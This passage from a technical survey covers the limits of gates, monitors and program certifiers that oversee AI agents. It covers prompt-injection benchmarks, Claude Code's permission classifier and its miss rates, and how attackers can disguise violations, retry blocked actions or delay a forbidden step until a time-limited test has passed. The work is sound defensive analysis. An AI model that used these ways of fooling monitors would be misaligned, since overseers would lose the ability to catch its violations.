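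Conversely, suppose that a gate is sound and transparent but P is not a safety property. Then some trace x violates P without having a bad prefix, so every finite prefix of x is also the start of some compliant trace. Let the agent propose the actions of x in order. At each step, some compliant trace matches x up to and including the proposed action. A transparent gate must allow the action in that compliant trace, and it must also allow it in x because the gate cannot yet distinguish the two traces. The gate therefore allows all of x, which violates P, so the gate is not sound.

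Finally, a program can recognise the good prefixes, because the gate itself can test any finite run by checking its actions one by one. If the run is a good prefix, some compliant trace begins with it, so a transparent gate allows every action. Otherwise, a sound gate blocks the first action that makes the run bad.

Ray's definition of soundness is slightly too weak for this proof, because it requires only that the run contain no bad prefix. The trace x has no bad prefix, so a gate that let x through would still count as sound, and there would be no contradiction. Requiring infinite traces to satisfy P, as above, fixes the proof.

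Ray also shows that a gate cannot enforce more policies by replacing actions instead of just blocking them, or by making random choices if it must be sound and transparent with probability one.

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" shows how the proof works. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it is not transparent, because the assistant might have been about to send the confirmation. If the gate allows the payment, the assistant may read mail forever without sending a confirmation, and the gate cannot reverse the payment.

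Irreversibility, which Ray gives as the reason gates and edit automata differ, is only part of the explanation. An irreversible payment can still wait in a queue before it goes out. The gate cannot use a queue because it must answer each proposal before receiving the next. If the confirmation does not need a receipt number, the firm could replace the two tools with one that prepares the payment and the confirmation, then sends them together. Even then, the bank might accept the payment while the mail server rejects the confirmation.

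A gate can enforce a similar safety property, that the next action after a payment must be its confirmation. After a payment, the assistant, like Schneider's seller, can then only send the confirmation or do nothing.

### What the theorem implies for lost work

If a gate can check with certainty whether a step is prohibited, it can enforce the rule and still let an assistant that would have obeyed anyway do everything it would have done without the gate. If such a gate does block permitted steps, the gate or the wording of the rule is at fault, and the manager can correct it without reducing safety.

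The gate may need a record of the agent's earlier actions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and later sends an email outside the organisation. Either step may be harmless alone, so the gate needs a record of the first to decide whether to block the second. To enforce a daily limit on payments to each supplier, it has to keep a running total per supplier. Ray proves a version of the theorem for gates that store values and counters like these.

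Transparency protects only runs that comply throughout. If the assistant proposes a forbidden payment, the gate blocks it, but the theorem does not guarantee that the assistant will find a permitted way to finish the job.

### Experiments in which gates raised task success

In 2026, two groups measured how gates affect the work of language-model agents. Both used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and evaluators check the final state of the database. In its airline tasks, the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbids it.

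Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran a small model, GPT-4o-mini, five times on each of 50 airline tasks. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. They then added four hand-written gates, one of which blocks a cancellation unless the booking qualifies for it. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat experiment with 15 new runs per task. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five original runs rose from 8% to 26%.

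The gates helped because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so breaking the policy also means failing the task. A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and can try something else. Reddy and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came from this explanation rather than the block itself. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, overall success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers did not replicate this result. In a small test on retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden requests, the gates made no clear difference.

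The four gates varied in accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked actions with the correct solutions, they found that the cancellation gate had been right all 161 times, but a gate for baggage rules had been right only 2 times out of 42. A gate that follows fixed rules can make the same mistake every time. Their software also lets an action through if the gate's code crashes, so the gates are not strictly sound. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five runs.

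Writing gates by hand takes time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates the work by having a language model turn a written policy into candidate rules, which an ordinary program then checks, repairing or rejecting the faulty ones. Yu and colleagues tested the resulting gates with Gemma 4 26B, running each of the 50 airline tasks five times and each of 114 retail tasks four times. They counted violations using a separate set of hand-written rules.

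| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed, average over single runs | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither change in single-run success is statistically significant. The gain in consistency on the airline tasks is clearer, with the chance of completing a task in both of two runs rising from 27.4% to 40.6%. The airline violation rate without a gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8% if one reads the policy as letting a single "yes" from the customer confirm several changes. With the gate, the agent made a third as many changes to the airline's database but did not complete fewer tasks.

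A correct gate can enforce a useless rule, as one of the faulty candidate rules shows. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. A gate could enforce this rule soundly and transparently, but the agent could never serve a customer. Yu and colleagues' program catches a rule that blocks itself this way, but it can miss two rules that block each other.

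They also tested the gates against prompt injection in the banking tasks of another benchmark, AgentDojo. The main rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. Without the gate, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded, and with it none of 288 did. But the gate also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Without an attack, task success was 70.8% with the gate and 79.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance with only 16 tasks. In other parts of AgentDojo, task success was as much as 76 percentage points lower with the gate.

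The gate also made the opposite error. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment prompted by the attacker's text, and the rule allowed it because the recipient was in the account's history. The user wants no fraudulent payments, but no program can check for that with certainty, so the rule about known accounts serves as a checkable substitute. By Ray's theorem, a gate can enforce the substitute without blocking anything the substitute permits. The theorem does not limit the harm or lost work caused by the difference between the substitute and what the user wants.

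### When doing nothing breaks the rule

Ray's theorem also assumes that blocking is harmless. In practice, a blocked agent may retry or switch to another plan, and in Ray's trials of fallible gates, some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. If the gate can check the rule with certainty, these reactions don't threaten soundness, because soundness covers every possible sequence of proposals, but they can still affect how much work gets done.

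Rules that require action pose a more serious problem. "Answer the manager within an hour" is a safety property, but the end of the hour completes its bad prefix, and no gate can block that. Schneider discusses a similar rule, that nobody be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. Halting the program does not help, because time continues to pass. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

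A gate can enforce a deadline for stopping, such as "halt within 60 seconds of a stop order", by blocking every action after the order arrives, as long as no action already under way outlasts the deadline. It cannot guarantee that an assistant will act on time.

In general, a gate can be both sound and transparent for a safety property only if it can block every event that might complete a bad prefix. If the passage of time, or an action by a customer or the bank, can complete a bad prefix, the gate has to act earlier to stay sound, and may have to block steps that have not broken any rule.

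### Dead ends and shields

Suppose the firm's account holds €1,000 and must never be overdrawn. The tax office will collect €600 on a day it chooses, and the payroll company will collect €300 sometime later. Customers may pay money in, but nobody knows when. The assistant proposes to pay an approved invoice for €200.

The payment would leave €800, so it would not break the rule. But the gate cannot block collections, and if both came before any customer paid, the account would be €100 overdrawn. A sound gate therefore has to block the invoice payment. If a customer would have paid in time, the gate has blocked a harmless payment, so it is not transparent. No gate can be both sound and transparent here, even though the rule is a safety property and the gate can always read the balance.

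Spending the last payment code on stationery left no way for the run to comply, so a gate that recognises the good prefixes of the whole requirement would have blocked it. After the €200 payment, by contrast, the run can still comply, but whether it does depends on when other people act.

To find the dead ends, the gate has to treat the situation as a game against its environment. Let W₀ be the set of all states in which the rule holds. Then calculate smaller sets, one after another:

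Wₖ₊₁ is the set of states in Wₖ from which the assistant has some choice, possibly doing nothing, that keeps the next state in Wₖ whatever the environment does.

If there are finitely many states, the sets eventually stop shrinking. The gate can keep the system within the final set forever, but a hostile environment can force a violation from any state outside it. The table shows the lowest balance in each set for the example, assuming the assistant can only pay money out or wait.

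| Set | Both collections due | Only payroll due | Neither due |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₀ | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| W₁ | €600 | €300 | €0 |
| W₂ | €900 | €300 | €0 |
| W₃ | €900 | €300 | €0 |

W₁ excludes states in which the next collection could overdraw the account. W₂ also excludes balances between €600 and €900 when both collections are due, because the tax payment could leave less than the €300 needed for payroll. W₃ is the same as W₂, so the calculation ends. Until the tax office collects, the gate can allow a payment only if it leaves at least €900 in the account.

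A gate that looks ahead in this way is called a shield. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, and in 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to agents that learn by trial and error. Ray places the theorem's gate in the same tradition. A shield can also replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Replacement adds nothing if blocking is harmless, as Ray assumes, but it matters when waiting is dangerous. If the firm had savings, for example, a shield could move money into the account before a collection was due.

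A shield needs much more information than whether the current step breaks a rule. Ray notes that shields assume a state that a program can check and a finite model of how it changes. For the firm's account, the model must include every collection that could occur, its largest possible amount, and the possible orders of collections. If the model includes events that never happen, the shield remains sound but blocks more than it needs to. If the model leaves out a collection that does happen, the account may be overdrawn even though the shield worked as designed. Jansen and colleagues extended shields to partly random environments in 2020, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

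Sometimes an accurate model shows that no gate can help. If the tax office could collect any amount at any time, W₁ would exclude every state with a tax collection due. The tax office could then overdraw the account even if the gate blocked every payment the assistant proposed.

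## What can be certified before a program runs

An office assistant that can write code may propose a single action, "run this script", which sets off thousands of payments and emails. A gate could check each payment or email before it goes out. But if the script will run somewhere the gate cannot reach, the overseer has to decide from the code alone whether to let it run.

### The halting problem

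In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program D could do this, someone could write a program G that takes the code of any program and runs D to check whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. G runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G receives its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G and no such program can exist.

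In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues derived a similar limit for harm. They consider a program that runs another program, T, and then harms people if T stops. T itself harms nobody because it has no contact with the outside world, so the combined program is harmful if and only if T stops. A checker that could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones would therefore solve the halting problem. In the office, the combined program might be a script that searches for the solution to a puzzle and sends the customer list to a competitor if it finds one. To know whether the script is safe, the overseer has to know whether the puzzle has a solution.

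Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953. If some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do, then no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it. The theorem does not cover rules about a program's text, such as "the script contains no payment command", which a checker can apply by reading the code.

### What evidence can prove about a program

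Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what an overseer can prove with certificates, which are finite pieces of evidence that a program can check in finite time. The search for a certificate, however, may never end.

If a script violates a prohibition such as "never send out the customer list", the number of steps it takes to send the list is a certificate of the violation, which anyone can check by running the script in isolation for that many steps. But no sound system of certificates covers every compliant script, because such a system would settle the halting problem. To find out whether a program T halts, one could write the script "run T, then send the list", and then run T while searching for a certificate that the script is safe. Either T would halt or the certificate would turn up, which would show that T never halts.

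Reading the code still helps a great deal, because many scripts can be proved compliant using an invariant. The theorem rules out only a method of proof that works for every compliant script. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and it was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passed every test of up to a million steps, but certifying it would require proving the conjecture.

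For "every request eventually gets an answer", certificates cannot cover all the violations either. Two scripts show why:

- On request number n, script A runs T for n steps. If T has stopped by then, the script loops forever, and otherwise it answers. It answers every request exactly if T never stops.
- On any request, script B runs T until it stops and then answers. It leaves requests unanswered exactly if T never stops.

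A certificate that A complies, or that B does not, would prove that T never stops. No sound system of certificates can prove this for every T that never stops. The table also includes a secrecy rule, and Pérez-Acle proves the same result for it.

| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
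| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| The published output is the same whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on a fixed number of steps and requests | Yes | Yes |

### The safe program that a sound checker leaves out

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given checker cannot certify. Suppose that the checker is sound, meaning here that it never certifies an unsafe program. The construction uses Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, by which a program can contain a reference to its own code. Let q be this script:

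Search for a certificate that the checker would accept as proof that q is safe. On finding one, send out the customer list.

If there were such a certificate, q would find it and send the list, and the checker would have certified an unsafe program. Since the checker is sound, no such certificate exists. So q searches forever and never sends anything, which makes it safe.

The overseer could add q to the approved programs by hand, but that creates a new checker, which has its own version of q. Every sound checker leaves out infinitely many safe programs. If it left out only finitely many, adding those by hand would produce a sound and complete checker, which cannot exist. The omitted programs need not be especially long. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers, and each q was between 938 and 949 characters longer than its checker.

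In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) use the same trick against gates that accept or reject an AI's proposed changes to itself. They construct an update that is an improvement only if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Making the gate's decisions random does not avoid the problem. If the gate always reaches a decision and is wrong at most a third of the time on any update, a program can simulate every possible outcome of its coin tosses and take the majority verdict. That program would be a gate that is never wrong, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the update harder to construct, but the update still exists, and an AI that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict the gate. The theorem covers only fully automatic gates, so it places no limit on a gate that consults a person.

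### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Anyone who is sure that the checker is sound knows something that the checker cannot certify, namely that q is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, turn this observation into a theorem about AI systems. They define three terms:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain.
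- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

No system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. For the task of checking whether programs always stop, the proof uses a program named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Its input is a pair: a program P and a record of the AI system's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, the Gödel program runs P on the same pair and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise it stops at once.

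If the AI system is accurate, the Gödel program always stops, because it runs P only when the system has correctly found that P always stops. But the system can never certify that the Gödel program itself always stops. If it did, someone could run the Gödel program on its own code and the record of that verdict, and the program's output would have to differ from itself. The system therefore has to abstain, even though anyone who trusts it can prove in a few lines that the program always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that the AI system always finishes and never enters such a state itself.

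The problem remains even if the system's answers can be less accurate. Suppose the system always finishes, and any probability it gives is within 0.25 of the true value. There is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system must always abstain.

The people in this theorem rely on an extra premise, that the system is accurate, and their proof fails if that premise is false. A second AI system with the premise built in could also certify the Gödel program, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that it would then face a Gödel program of its own. Their definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, because a system fails it by missing one problem that a person can solve, even if it outperforms people on all the others. For an overseer, the theorem means that an accurate checker must abstain on some safe programs, but not that it must approve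 any unsafe ones.

### What a time limit costs

If a script may run for at most T steps, an overseer can determine whether it breaks a prohibition by running it in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can read the code and always give the right answer much sooner.

The proof uses a script that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the verdict is "permitted", the script performs the forbidden action, and if it is "forbidden", the script does nothing. A verdict that arrives with time to spare is wrong either way. Suppose that the checker takes t steps to judge this script, that the script needs c steps to simulate each step of the checker, and that it needs a further a steps to act. Then a checker that is always right must satisfy, approximately:

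t ≥ (T − a)/c − (a term that grows like log T)

The constants do not depend on the time limit T, so the computation needed for checking grows in proportion to T. The proof requires a computer on which programs can simulate one another efficiently, but it does not rely on any unproved conjecture about which problems are hard.

Pérez-Acle tried the construction on eight checkers, with time limits T from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the script for the full time was always right and took T + 1 steps. The other seven, including one that simulated half the allowed time and one that searched the code for the forbidden command, were wrong at every limit about the scripts written against them.

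Real computers have finite memory, so a checker can in principle determine whether a program will ever do something forbidden, but this can take too long to be practical. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it has done nothing forbidden after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will never do anything forbidden. But for some programs, any checker that is always correct needs a number of steps proportional to 2^m, which is about 10^30 for only 100 bits of memory.

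The theorem concerns worst cases, so it does not limit a checker's average speed. It also does not apply to a checker that may abstain. But if the overseer needs a verdict for every script, running the script in a sandbox and blocking any forbidden action takes about as long, in the worst case, as the best possible check.

### Lists of programs that may run

An overseer rarely needs a verdict on every possible program. The manager needs the assistant to run certain kinds of script, such as ones that total invoices, and can do without many other harmless ones. Let O be the set of programs that the overseer must admit, and P the set of all permitted programs. The overseer then needs a set A such that:

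O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet these conditions exactly when an algorithm can decide membership in some such A. If the gatekeeper may keep a program waiting indefinitely, certificates for the members of A are enough. If the gatekeeper must admit every permitted program, A must equal P, and no such gatekeeper exists for the three requirements above. Any set between O and P is sound, so its usefulness depends on how much of the wanted work it includes.

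Operating systems already use such a list. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes eBPF, which lets users load their own programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, once a verifier has checked them. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes a two-step check. The first step rejects any program with loops or with instructions that can never run. The verifier also tracks the range of values each variable can take and ensures that the program calls kernel functions only with valid arguments. Different kinds of program may call different sets of functions, according to the kernel documentation.

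A ban on loops rejects many harmless programs, but it makes the safety of the rest much easier to check. It also secures a liveness property, termination, because a program without loops can only move forward through its code and must finish.

Proof-carrying code requires the author of a program to do the difficult part, which is proving that the program obeys the rules. The overseer's checker only has to confirm that each step of the proof is valid. An assistant could supply such proofs with its scripts, and the manager would then need to trust only the checker and the rules, not the assistant. The method still excludes infinitely many safe programs, including q, and in practice it also excludes any script whose proof the assistant cannot find.

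The overseer can also change the requirement. Pérez-Acle shows that certificates can cover every compliant program if some finite record of each program's behaviour proves that it complies, whatever the program does later. "Given the test invoice, the script asks for approval before its first payment" meets this condition. This requirement is much weaker than "the script never pays without approval", because it covers only the first payment and only the test invoice.

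### How often simple tests and lists go wrong

Pérez-Acle studied how much these limits matter for programs not designed to exploit them by generating 2.2 million random programs, each 4 to 24 instructions long, for a simple imaginary computer. Only 1.6% were unsafe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had not performed the forbidden operation by then.

| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs that passed |
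|---|---|
| 8 | From 0% of those with 4 instructions to 30.2% of those with 24 |
| 16 | 2.9% of those with 24 instructions |
| 32 | 0.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 64 | Two programs in total |
| 128 or more | None |

A short test catches nearly all violations by random programs, but it is easy to defeat on purpose. A program that counts down from d before it acts can delay the forbidden operation until step 2d + 3, so counting down from 2,047 is enough to pass the longest test, which ran for 4,096 steps. Results from random programs are also weak evidence about the code that AI systems write, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges.

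The secrecy test wrongly rejected some compliant programs, and giving it more time did not eliminate the error. It ran each program once with each of two secrets and compared the outputs so far. In tests of 64 steps or more, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs still wrongly rejected after 1,024 and 4,096 steps. In every case, the two runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one was ahead of the other whenever the test stopped.

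Pérez-Acle also measured how many compliant systems a very simple list excludes, using every possible system with three, four or five states. A list of systems with no forbidden operation anywhere admitted no unsafe systems, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe three-state systems and 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. For secrecy, a list of systems that publish nothing admitted 35.3% of the compliant three-state systems and 10.9% of the compliant five-state ones. An exact check is possible for systems this small, so these losses come from the crudeness of the lists and not from the halting problem. A better list can admit many more systems. Sound methods certified 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions for safety.

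### Whether only narrow systems can be certified

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, is impossible in principle. They assume that such a machine must be able to run any program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge objected that overseers deal with particular programs. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares this to mathematics, where people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement. Engineers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing powerful AI, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

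Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. That may be true, but it is a judgement about what useful systems need and does not follow from the halting problem. CSER also observes that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. A hostile AI might make that effort, but an admission list would exclude the program.

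In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the stronger claim that only narrow systems can be certified to stay safe. The main theorem is that if a rule by which programs rewrite themselves turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next rewrite will change whether it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and classes such systems as narrow.

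A small example shows that this inference is mistaken. In this example, a program is safe if it answers every input. Under the rewriting rule, the new version first computes the old version's answer to input 0. If that answer is 0, the new version runs forever. Otherwise, it gives the old version's answer to the current input, plus 1. The rule makes a program that always answers 0 unsafe, and it meets the theorem's other conditions, so no algorithm can predict its effect on every program. But if the original program answers 1 to every input, the next version always answers 2, the one after that always answers 3, and so on. The behaviour changes with every rewrite, but a one-line induction proves that every version is safe.

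Something similar could work for the office assistant if it rewrites its own letter-writing code every night but can pay invoices only through a separate gate that its updates cannot change. A single proof about the gate would then cover the payments made by every future version.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any scheme that examines behaviour on finitely many inputs can pass a system that misbehaves on others. This limits testing, but a checker that reads the code can reason about all inputs at once, as the induction does. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, and that whether a deployed system ever goes wrong undetected is an empirical question. Exhaustive search is infeasible for a large system, so certifying one depends on finding a proof, and none of these theorems shows that no such proof exists for a given system.

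### Rules that leave out the real harm

Every certificate depends on a precise statement of what the program must not do. Alfonseca and colleagues assume an explicit operation that harms people, and Pérez-Acle warns that the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Most real harms are harder to specify, so a checker may have to use a substitute rule. The gate that allowed payments only to known accounts used such a rule, but a supplier with a known account could still bill the firm for goods that never arrived.

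Proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful is much harder than proving that its software refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. The first proof requires an accurate model of how every possible sequence affects the human body, while the second is an ordinary problem in program verification. The narrower proof would be worth having, though it would not cover a new pathogen or a machine whose owner had replaced the software.

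A precise measure can also drift away from what people want when a system changes repeatedly. Moser and colleagues describe a gate that accepts an update only if it raises the number of tasks completed within a time limit. Suppose the original program completes all 20 tasks correctly but too slowly to count, and each update makes one task fast enough but breaks another. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can complete at all has fallen from 20 to 10, even though the gate applied its rule correctly every time. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss in this case. A longer limit would not help a manager whose measure omits something other than slow work, such as whether the goods arrived.

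## Overseers that make mistakes: missed violations against blocked work

To enforce a rule like "never send the customer list outside the firm", the manager's gate has to rely on a judge that can be wrong, such as a language model that gives each proposed action a suspicion score. The gate blocks every action whose score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violations that get through, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that get blocked. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

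### The best possible rule for given information

Suppose the gate has to stop fraudulent payments and can check only whether the account is new and whether the amount is unusual. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the gate sees | Share of fraudulent payments | Share of genuine payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account, unusual amount | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| New account, usual amount | 30% | 6% | 5 |
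| Known account, unusual amount | 15% | 12% | 1.25 |
| Known account, usual amount | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

A gate that blocks only the top row misses 50% of the fraud and blocks 2% of genuine payments. Blocking the top two rows misses 20% of the fraud and blocks 8% of genuine payments. The corresponding figures are 5% and 20% for the top three rows, and 0% and 100% for all four. Joining these points with straight lines gives the curve of misses against false blocks. A gate can reach the points in between by randomly choosing which payments in one row to block.

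The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, implies that no rule using the same information can do better than this curve. Any other rule blocks some payments in a lower row while allowing some in a higher one. In the top row, each percentage point of genuine payments blocked stops 25 percentage points of fraud, compared with 5 in the second row. Blocking payments in the higher row first therefore stops more fraud for the same number of false blocks. The lemma also applies to a panel of judges or a judge that reasons for an hour, if they see only these two facts.

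Ray proves that a gate with no misses must block at least the share of permitted actions whose evidence could also come from a violation. In the table, that share is 100%, because some fraudulent payments look exactly like routine ones. If fraudsters never used known accounts, the gate could allow the payments in the bottom two rows and miss no fraud while blocking only 8% of genuine payments.

Only better information lowers the curve. Ray tested one extra fact, the source of an instruction, on 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same proposed action, but the request came from the user in one and from untrusted text in the other. A judge given only the action can do no better than chance at telling them apart. When the judges were also given the source, a larger model (7 billion parameters) scored the unauthorised case higher in 116 pairs. A smaller model (3 billion) did so in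 only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest. The extra fact makes a better rule possible, but a weak judge may fail to use it.

Extra text can make a judge worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The gate uses a language model to classify proposed actions, and it performed worse when its input also included the agent's messages and tool results. Facts about the setting, such as whether a code repository is public, helped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that changes of this kind helped cut misses on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

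### Choosing a point on the curve

Claude Code's gate checks actions in two stages. The first is a quick check, which alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second is a slower check that reasons about the actions the first one flagged, using the same input. Adding it reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions but misses on only 52, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a significantly higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

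The best threshold for blocking an action depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a missed violation is 50 times as harmful as a false block, and let p be the probability that an action is a violation. Blocking then has lower expected harm than allowing the action whenever 50p > 1 − p, which holds for any p above 1/51, or about 2%. The gate should therefore block many actions that are probably fine.

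*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used this cost ratio for the most dangerous of 125 proposed actions, many of them chosen to be ambiguous or deceptive. The best policy under that ratio referred almost every action to a person, and avoiding all misses required a false-alarm rate of about 100%. Which actions count as misses is also debatable. Turan was the only person who labelled the actions, and three reviewers simulated by a language model agreed only moderately about them, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

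### How errors add up over a long task

If a gate misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in H violations is:

1 − (1 − β)^H

An overseer that misses 1% of violations has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of missing at least one in 100. Likewise, if it wrongly blocks 5% of permitted steps, the chance that 100 permitted steps all go through is 0.6% (0.95^100).

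An ordinary assistant does not attempt a violation at every step. If each step is a violation with probability q, the chance of at least one miss in H steps becomes 1 − (1 − qβ)^H. With q and β both at 1%, that chance is only about 1% over 100 steps. But an adversary can attempt violations far more often, and may need only one to succeed.

Limiting the number of attempts helps. Claude Code stops and escalates to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would still be 43% over three attempts and 98% over 20.

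But attempts are rarely independent. A gate with a blind spot may let through every violation of one kind and none of another. Without independence, we can only say that the chance of at least one miss is at most Hβ. To guarantee that this chance is at most 5% over 100 violations, the gate needs a miss rate of at most 0.05% per violation.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false blocks. If errors are independent, 100 permitted actions would all pass the quick check about once in 7,000 tries, but would all pass the two-stage gate 67% of the time. A false block in Claude Code usually leads to one retry, because the agent learns why the gate blocked the action and looks for another way.

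### Certificates that a gate can meet by blocking everything

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that guarantees a target miss rate τ without assuming that the judge is any good. It has three steps:

1. Collect n known violations and have the judge score them.
2. Calculate k, which is (n + 1)τ rounded down.
3. Block every action that scores at least as high as the k-th lowest of the n scores. If k is 0, block everything.

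With 99 known violations and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold. The method assumes that the next violation is exchangeable with the known ones, meaning that every ordering of all n + 1 is equally likely, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The new violation gets through only if it ranks among the lowest k. The probability of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is never more than τ.

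*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to other kinds of loss. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, the key assumption is that a stricter setting never increases the loss.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples and over all violations, so a gate can satisfy it and still miss every violation of some rare kind. It also places no limit on false blocks, so even with a judge that scores at random, a gate can meet any target by blocking nearly everything.

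If there are too few known violations, the gate blocks everything, even with an excellent judge. A 5% target needs at least 19 known violations, because k is 0 for any smaller number. For a task with H steps, Ray divides the target by H, so limiting the chance of any miss in 100 steps to 5% requires at least 1,999. Calibrating on whole recorded tasks avoids the division, so 19 tasks could be enough, but this requires the stronger assumption that whole recorded tasks are exchangeable with future ones.

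Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from the benchmark AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Each calibration used half the data, which included too few violations for a target of missing at most 5% of them, so all 23 gates blocked everything. At a 10% target, a gate using the model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of ordinary requests. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the margin of error allowed for a rate as high as 26.4%, so the test did not confirm that the gate had met the target.

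These judges saw short instructions without any context. On a different set of 60 proposed tool calls, also with a 10% target, the false-block rate was 58% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3% for one with 7 billion. Both missed at most about 7% of violations. Both gates had the same certified guarantee, but only the one using the larger model would have been much use.

### Attackers who change what the judge sees

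Calibration on past violations does not protect against an attacker who disguises new ones. Ray models an attacker who can change the judge's view of an action, within some budget, without changing the action itself. The robustness margin, η, is the largest increase in the miss rate that this attacker can cause at any threshold. If the original calibration limited the chance of an unsafe task to δ, the limit under attack is:

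δ + Hη

To restore the limit to δ, the overseer has to calibrate to a stricter target for each step:

τ = δ/H − η

Suppose δ is 5% and η is 2%. For a single step, the target falls from 5% to 3%, and the number of known violations needed rises from 19 to 33. For a task of ten steps, δ/H is 0.5%, which is less than η, so the target is negative and the gate has to block everything.

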